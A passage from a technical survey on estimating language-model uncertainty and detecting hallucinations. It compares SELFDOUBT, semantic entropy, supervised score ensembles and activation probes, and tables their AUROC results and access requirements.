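| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
| HVR | 1 | 0.751 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| SELFDOUBT | 1 | 0.790 |

SELFDOUBT beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations while generating a tenth as much text. The two had nearly equal AURAC, which measures accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain answers. SELFDOUBT's advantage over simply combining trace length and stated confidence could be due to chance (p = 0.15), so counting doubtful words may add little to measuring trace length.

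The comparison also gives SELFDOUBT two signals and semantic entropy only one. A closer comparison would be with the combination of agreement and stated confidence from two samples. That combination did very well in the tests by Del and colleagues, but Pandey and colleagues didn't include it.

Traces with no expressions of doubt were the most reliable. They made up 25% of the total, and 96% of their answers were right, compared with about 80% overall. Their share ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only seven such traces, four of them with right answers. A provider can also change how it summarises reasoning, which would change the word counts even if the model stayed the same.

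### Combining signals with labelled answers

When some marked answers are available, a classifier can learn how to weight several scores. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard tested this in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), using two Gemini 2.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o on nine datasets of questions, programming problems and long texts. They combined scores based on token probabilities, the models' assessments of their own answers, and ten samples per question.

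The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 cases. Simple methods such as logistic regression often stopped improving after 100 to 200 marked answers. The calibration error of the best combination never exceeded 0.06, so combining scores also solves much of the problem of turning them into percentages, at least on questions like those used for training.

Chauhan and colleagues then trained the combination on one dataset and tested it on another from the same field, such as a different set of mathematics problems. It still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases and tied in two. Training on a different dataset never lowered its AUROC by more than 0.03 compared with training on questions from the test dataset. They picked the best type of classifier and the best single score with hindsight, so the results for both are somewhat optimistic. They didn't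 test transfer between models or between fields, such as from mathematics to trivia.

Combining signals doesn't always remove the need for samples. The table averages the AUROC of the best combination over five datasets with short answers.

| Model | One answer's token probabilities | Text only, with ten samples | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.709 | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.662 | 0.798 | 0.845 |
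| GPT-4o | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.785 |

One answer's token probabilities were about as informative as the text of ten samples for the two GPT-4o models, but much less informative for the Gemini models. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the text of its samples. Whether a single answer is enough can therefore depend more on the model than on the method.

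### What access each method needs

| Method | Access for each query | Needed once, for setup |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | Ten samples for each of 1,000 to 2,000 questions |
| Correctness probe | Activations | Marked answers |
| Token probe for long texts | Activations of the same model or of another open one | Texts with each entity checked |
| Perplexity, EPR | Token probabilities | Nothing |
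| WEPR | About ten token probabilities per step | Marked answers |
| Logit Magnitude | Raw token scores | Typical range of scores on training questions |
| MetaUE | The prompt | Raw token scores for many thousands of answers |
| SELFDOUBT | Reasoning text or summary, stated confidence | 90 unmarked traces |
| Supervised combination | Whatever its component scores need | At least 100 marked answers |

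Reading activations requires running an open model, so customers of a commercial service can use a probe only by passing the finished text through a second model. Some services return token probabilities for the answer. According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's returns them for at most 20 candidates per token. Commercial reasoning services don't return token probabilities for the reasoning, according to Pandey and colleagues. For a closed reasoning model, that leaves the visible reasoning, the stated confidence and repeated sampling.
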